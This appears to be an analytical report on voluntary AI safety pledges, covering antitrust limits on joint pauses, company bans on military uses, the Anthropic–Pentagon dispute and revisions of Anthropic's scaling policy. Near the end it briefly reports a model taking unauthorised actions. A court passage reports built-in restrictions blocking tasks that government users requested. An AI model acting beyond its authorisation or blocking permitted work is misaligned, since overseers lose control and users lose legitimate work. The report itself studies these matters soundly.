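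The pledge's strongest promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, is the hardest for outsiders to check. They would have to know what the company measured, what it concluded, and whether anyone inside disagreed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By then two signatories, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission outside reviews.

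Governments have not always made checking easier. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release, but it had no plans to publish the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer could pass or fail those tests without the public knowing what they were. The Paris signatories, by contrast, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. A few weeks after they signed, there was little to judge them on, but outsiders will be able to see whether they publish those findings.

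### Whether loose pledges prepare the ground for law

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that even a loose promise can set a standard for responsible companies, which legislators can later make compulsory. The Seoul pledge supports this argument. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before it, and nine more companies did so afterward. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, close to the deadline. California and the European Union have since created legal duties based on such frameworks.

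The Seoul pledge was only part of the cause. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges existed, and the three leading developers had already written their frameworks when the Seoul pledge was signed. The pledge probably added a common format and a deadline, which brought in companies that might otherwise have waited.

In its 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration promised to follow the commitments with an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Three years after the first pledge, the White House therefore obtained another. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised them before.

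The September accord says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. But Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes, and legislators who don't want to act can cite it as evidence that the companies are dealing with the problem. No one can know whether Congress would have acted without the pledges. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Congress's inaction on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of reaching consensus.

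King writes for the Tuck School of Business that successful programmes rely on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from campaign groups to discipline members. The AI accord appears to lack such discipline. Trump removed much of the threat of regulation on the day of the accord by promising that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. By contrast, the brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord faced furious customers and a union that could take them to arbitration.

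### When rivals may agree to hold back

Even companies that want a stricter pledge face a legal obstacle, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who suffers a loss from one can sue for three times the damage. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty contains a similar ban but exempts agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm.

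Safety motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. The US National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that a profession may not decide for itself that competition is bad for safety. If five AI developers agreed to release no new model for a year for safety reasons, they would be making much the same argument, and a customer could reply that they had protected their existing products from competition.

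Regulators also worry that companies will agree to limit work that benefits the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed a modest common standard of testing, and the public might see the agreement as a safety pledge.

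A competition authority may object to an agreement between companies even if it benefits the public. In 2013 Dutch electricity companies planned to close five old coal plants together as part of a national energy agreement. The Dutch competition authority objected that the environmental gains were too small to compensate customers for higher electricity prices. The government later forced the plants to close by setting efficiency requirements in law, which each company could obey without an agreement with the others.

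Much of what AI companies have pledged so far carries less antitrust risk. They can usually share information about dangerous flaws, develop common tests and publish their own policies, provided they do not coordinate prices or release dates. Each company can also hold back a release on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Because that decision did not depend on a promise from a rival, it raised no competition problem, but it also did not limit what rivals could release.

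Penalizing violations is also difficult. An industry without a regulator might punish a firm that breaks its pledge by refusing to do business with it, as the Accord's brands did with unsafe factories. But if the leading cloud companies jointly refused computing power to a developer that broke a safety pledge, the developer could sue them for an illegal boycott. This risk gives the drafters of joint pledges a legitimate reason to leave out sanctions, though it does not explain vague thresholds or missing deadlines.

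An agreement between companies can be unlawful even if the White House invited them to make it. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing because officials had known about it and gone along with it. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop a private lawsuit, and only legislation would fully protect them.

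Hollywood's studios faced less legal risk when they accepted common limits on synthetic performers, because US antitrust law largely exempts terms that employers jointly negotiate with a union over wages and working conditions. AI developers that want to slow down together have no union to negotiate with and no such exemption, so a lasting joint pause would probably need a statute that requires or permits it.

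## Company bans on military and police uses of AI

A company can avoid the antitrust risk of a joint pledge by turning away certain customers on its own, but it can also reverse that decision without anyone else's agreement. In 2018 Google ruled out AI for weapons, and in 2020 Amazon, Microsoft and IBM restricted police use of facial recognition. OpenAI once banned all military use of its models. Google and OpenAI have since dropped their bans. The limits on police use have lasted, but they have large gaps. Anthropic included two limits in its terms for the US defence department's use of its models, and in 2026 the department blacklisted the company for refusing to remove them.

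### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most Google staff learned of the contract in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published a set of AI principles.

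The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The phrase "principal purpose" made it arguable whether the weapons ban covered even Maven, because Google could have described Maven as software for analysing images.

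The pledge probably cost Google some business. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that has no list of excluded uses. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google disclosed the change in a note on the 2018 announcement and in a new post, where it cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Readers had to compare the two versions to see what Google had removed. Ten months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

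### The facial recognition bans of 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their facial recognition software within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd. Researchers had already shown that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on white men. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

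Microsoft's promise lasts until Congress passes such a law, which it has not done. In 2024 the company widened the limit by barring US police departments from using Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, for facial recognition. But the original promise covered only US police departments, not federal agencies or foreign police.

Amazon's pause was due to end in June 2021, but the company extended it "until further notice" and does not appear to have lifted it. Its service terms later described a narrower limit than the 2020 announcement had. They cover only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, describing its purpose as finding things such as weapons and nudity in images. The pause allows such a project as long as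 it does not compare faces.

In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 letter, which had ruled out "general purpose" facial recognition. A system for one government client is arguably not general purpose, but few people who read the letter would have expected IBM to build one for the police.

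These bans cost the companies little. Rekognition's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying Amazon about $7 a month. The companies therefore had little to gain from breaking the bans, which probably explains the bans' survival better than the strength of their wording does. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

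Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January the company published a shorter policy that still banned developing or using weapons with its service but left out the military ban. It said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. Two days later The Intercept reported the omission, and OpenAI then said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

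Larger projects followed. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its October 2025 usage policy prohibits national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Under the original ban, any customer could see that military use was forbidden, whereas OpenAI now decides case by case and outsiders cannot see how.

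### The terms Anthropic refused to drop

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the terms were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

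In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the defence department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand beyond GenAI.mil by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts.

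The Pentagon argues that commanders have to know their software will work, and that they cannot be sure of this if the supplier reserves a say over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs a software company.

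Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do. His second point exposes a weakness in the term "any lawful use". The term adds no limits beyond the law that already binds the Pentagon, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what that law permits.

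Two episodes made Pentagon officials more suspicious of Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Commanders could hardly wait for permission during an attack. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and nobody has shown that the company tried to prevent it.

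### The measures against Anthropic

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later held the inconsistency of these threats against the government, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

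Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work that had nothing to do with the military. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers described a narrower rule in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

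The formal designations came in March under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
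| Before the final ruling | Judge suspended the measures on 26 March | Judges refused on 8 April to suspend the label |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also struck down the wider federal ban and the order to contractors. Much of her reasoning relied on technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The department tests each new version before using it, and its lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

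The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Its majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were irrelevant. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to change a model already in use, but it trains the next one, and the department could not keep using old software forever. The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. It found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

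Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also reports the court's statement that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. This is a fair practical complaint, but it concerns how Anthropic trains the model rather than the two contract terms. Lin's order describes only one such incident, in which a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

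Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must also accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. For suppliers with limits of their own, this is the ruling's most worrying consequence, because a limit stated openly in a contract can be used as evidence of risk.

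Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now the label under the 2018 law remains in force. The Pentagon has been moving its classified work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it was about to finish.

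### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes department policy, so it could in principle loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. If a court agreed, later policy changes would not loosen the limit.

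After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A system that collects Americans' data while targeting foreigners might not breach the ban, because it covers only intentional surveillance. OpenAI also kept some practical controls that Anthropic lacked. It runs the models from its own cloud with its own safety software, and staff with security clearances stay involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to employees. But a weaker clause that the supplier can monitor may restrain a customer more than a strict one it can't check.

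### What a signed clause changes

Google and OpenAI removed their bans by editing their own web pages, but the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove its terms. The two sides exchanged emails and draft wording for three months, which left a record that a judge could later quote.

Anthropic resembled a union in that it was the counterparty to terms limiting the Pentagon's use of AI and could refuse to change them. It was much worse placed than a union to notice a breach, because it could not see any military prompts in the way a dockworker can see a new crane. The chance of detection was close to zero unless somebody inside the government talked.

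A signature also protects a limit only while the other party still wants it. If Anthropic had given in, the two sides could have deleted both terms from a contract that the public might never have read. Anthropic has rewritten other promises when it chose to, including its promise to pause, which no customer had signed.

The larger difficulty is that this customer was also the government. Losing an ordinary customer that disliked a term would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, the maximum value of its direct agreement. But Anthropic told the court that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the dispute, and one partner had already switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. *Anthropic’s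 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus listed the dispute among the risks to investors.

The worst of these losses had not occurred by August. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Lin answered that her order suspending the measures had protected it. Even a complete victory in court would not restore the two limits, because although Anthropic can stop the government from changing the terms, the Pentagon may lawfully choose another supplier.

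### Staff protest as enforcement

Nobody outside Google could have enforced its 2018 pledge, so enforcement was left to the employees who had brought it about. The 4,000 who signed the Maven letter were just under 5% of the workforce at Google's parent company. They succeeded partly because the contract was small and Google was competing hard for engineers, who could find other jobs within weeks.

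Later protests at Google achieved much less. In April 2024 workers occupied offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. The following month nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, asked the company to end its military work. They too were about 5% of their workforce, so the share who signed does not explain why only the first letter worked. By then Google had cut 12,000 jobs, military contracts were larger, and managers had shown they would dismiss protesters. When Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025, staff objected but could not reverse it.

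Employees who protest about a customer also have little legal protection. US labour law covers joint action over pay and working conditions, and an employer can argue that the choice of customers is neither. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed in their personal capacities, and the brief did not bind their employers.

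Protests have worked better when staff could cite a rule the company still had. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and some of its employees had been campaigning against its Israeli military contracts for more than a year. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. It kept its other work for the defence ministry, and it had already fired several of the protesters.

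Microsoft had two advantages that Anthropic lacked. It hosted the data on its own servers, so it could switch the services off, and Israel's defence ministry had no power to bar American companies from doing business with Microsoft.

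## How AI companies' promises to pause were rewritten

Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework on 24 February 2026, the same day the US defence secretary gave the company three days to drop its limits on military use. The new version left out a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind.

The framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and logs its changes, which makes the wording of this commitment unusually easy to trace.

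### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them in detail once it knew more.

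The promise to pause followed from this structure. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Later versions stated the commitment more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

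The policy also had an escape clause, which lets a party drop a commitment under stated conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares two versions of the clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to prevent that catastrophe. An ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have justified loosening the restrictions.

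Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, greatly widened the clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not only a malicious or reckless one, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic added that it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog for every version. The entry for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes, including new thresholds and a new timetable for tests, but omits the wider escape clause, the amendment that most weakened the promise to pause.

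### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also reported on its first year under the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and many companies would not have disclosed the delay. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules. The new policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. It also dropped the sixfold margin because existing methods could not measure it with confidence.

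Version 2.0 also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. An argument can cover dangers that a fixed test misses, but the change made a breach harder to prove, because outsiders can check whether a model failed a named test much more easily than they can show that an argument is too weak.

Anthropic's 2025 amendments were narrower. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could help states' weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company was developing models at the level below.

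Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people tricking a model into helping with weapons, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model would not much affect that danger. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic loosened the requirements eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model and had to meet the standard.

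### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching another threshold. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's risks anyway, and two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold.

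The table compares the last version before the rewrite with version 3.4, which keeps the structure of version 3.0. In the policy, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold | A highly capable model exists or is imminent, and either no rival will have one soon or every such rival has strong safeguards |
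| Required action | No training or deployment "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep risks acceptable | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Exception | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without "equivalent" safeguards | If Anthropic is ahead, the duty ends once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The same two people, plus the board and a separate trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major role |
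| Outside review | A yearly check on procedure, and comments from outside experts | A yearly check on procedure, and a full review of any heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model |

The new duty to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and so would lose little by delaying, or when every relevant rival is also careful, so no one can exploit the delay. In a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the new policy allows a pause but does not require one. Anthropic gives that kind of race as its reason for rewriting the policy.

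Some commitments remained unconditional. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones against chemical and biological weapons, to let staff report violations anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the company can change these promises. Its board can approve a new version of the policy in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic may publish it on the day it takes effect.

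Other safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. The most important is security strong enough to stop a government's hackers from stealing a model. Another is preventing even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to advocate for these recommendations but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

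Version 3.0 also added three requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it must cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Finally, it must make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it need not delay a release.

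By April Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects promised in its roadmap. It had also aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can therefore meet a goal it is free to miss, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

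### Four revisions in 134 days

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between 24 February and 8 July. Much of the work went into defining one threshold, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the development of better AI.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or researchers who were twice as productive. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.1 also added that a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also stated that the company remained free to pause whenever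 it saw fit.

Version 3.2, in late April, strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company.

Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team build a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the bar to weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, but it requires more of the model, which must be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

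Version 3.4 made the research threshold harder to reach. Under version 3.1, the threshold could arguably have been crossed if AI only kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half, because progress would then be twice as fast as without AI. Version 3.4 excludes that case by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which doesn't include progress at a steady pace.

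The same version requires Anthropic to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic cites its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some material. These are reasonable concerns, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important. The company must acknowledge each redaction, which partly compensates for this.

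### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its promise to pause is that its rivals would not stop. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

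Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged candour. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it could have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. The tests were rarely conclusive. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

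The third reason is that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had not yet defined the upper levels of its policy. It could have made them easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

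Critics reply that Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was about to matter. In 2023 its models were far from the higher thresholds, so it gave up almost nothing by promising to pause, and the promise earned it goodwill. By 2026 a pause could have been very expensive. Anthropic's own account supports this chronology, since the company described the rewrite as a decision to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". By then Anthropic had more to gain from breaking the promise and faced no greater penalty for doing so, which made the condition for keeping a limit harder to meet.

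People had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He does not name the promise to pause, but someone who turned down another job partly because of it cannot easily reverse that choice. Other companies had also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

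Anthropic's promise was never absolute, as its defenders can point out, because a footnote contained an escape clause. Most people who praised the promise had probably not read that footnote. Williams and Freund note that many people believed the commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company also did not invoke the clause.

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned governments in a way that no risk report can. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports, and they point out that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

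They thought two considerations outweighed these concerns. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so in their view the company had given up less than it seemed. They also thought an open retreat with more disclosure was better than the realistic alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause when the time came. Using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding.

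That comparison leaves out some intermediate options, as Williams and Freund partly recognise. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have done either without a rival's cooperation. The argument about rivals is therefore a better reason for dropping an open-ended pause than for making so few other unconditional promises.

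### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

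Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the closest equivalent threshold required security against theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic could not provide it, the company would have had to pause or invoke the escape clause. Under version 3.4, which was still the policy in mid-November, the company may continue training, but it must pursue its security projects, log and monitor its AI development, and submit its risk reports to outside review.

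The announcement gives some support to Anthropic's argument about candour. The company had raised the threshold in July and still declared in November that it had met the higher one, when a declaration no longer threatened to stop its work. But a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors, and that risk may have encouraged disclosure more than the new policy did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Five days before the filing, the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

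Anthropic has paused some training since it dropped the promise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in July, one of which involved a model taking unauthorised actions. Reassigned staff had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

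In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model to help develop more capable ones.

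The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, despite the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, and the six-week delay is much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required. Still, the rise suggests that a company can slow down a little on its own without a commercial disaster.

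These pauses show that Anthropic will sometimes stop without having promised to. They do not replace a promise, because the company chose when each pause began and sets the conditions for ending it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him, so nobody could show that he had broken his word.

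### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

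The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. Google therefore distinguished a company's plans from industry recommendations a year before Anthropic did. Its clause does not require a public announcement or set a minimum level for the company's safeguards.

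OpenAI's conditions make its clause the more demanding of the two, and in some ways more demanding than the one Anthropic had in 2024. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. To do that, it would have to compare its safeguards with a rival's, and companies keep many details of their security secret.

### How two companies can lower or raise each other's standards

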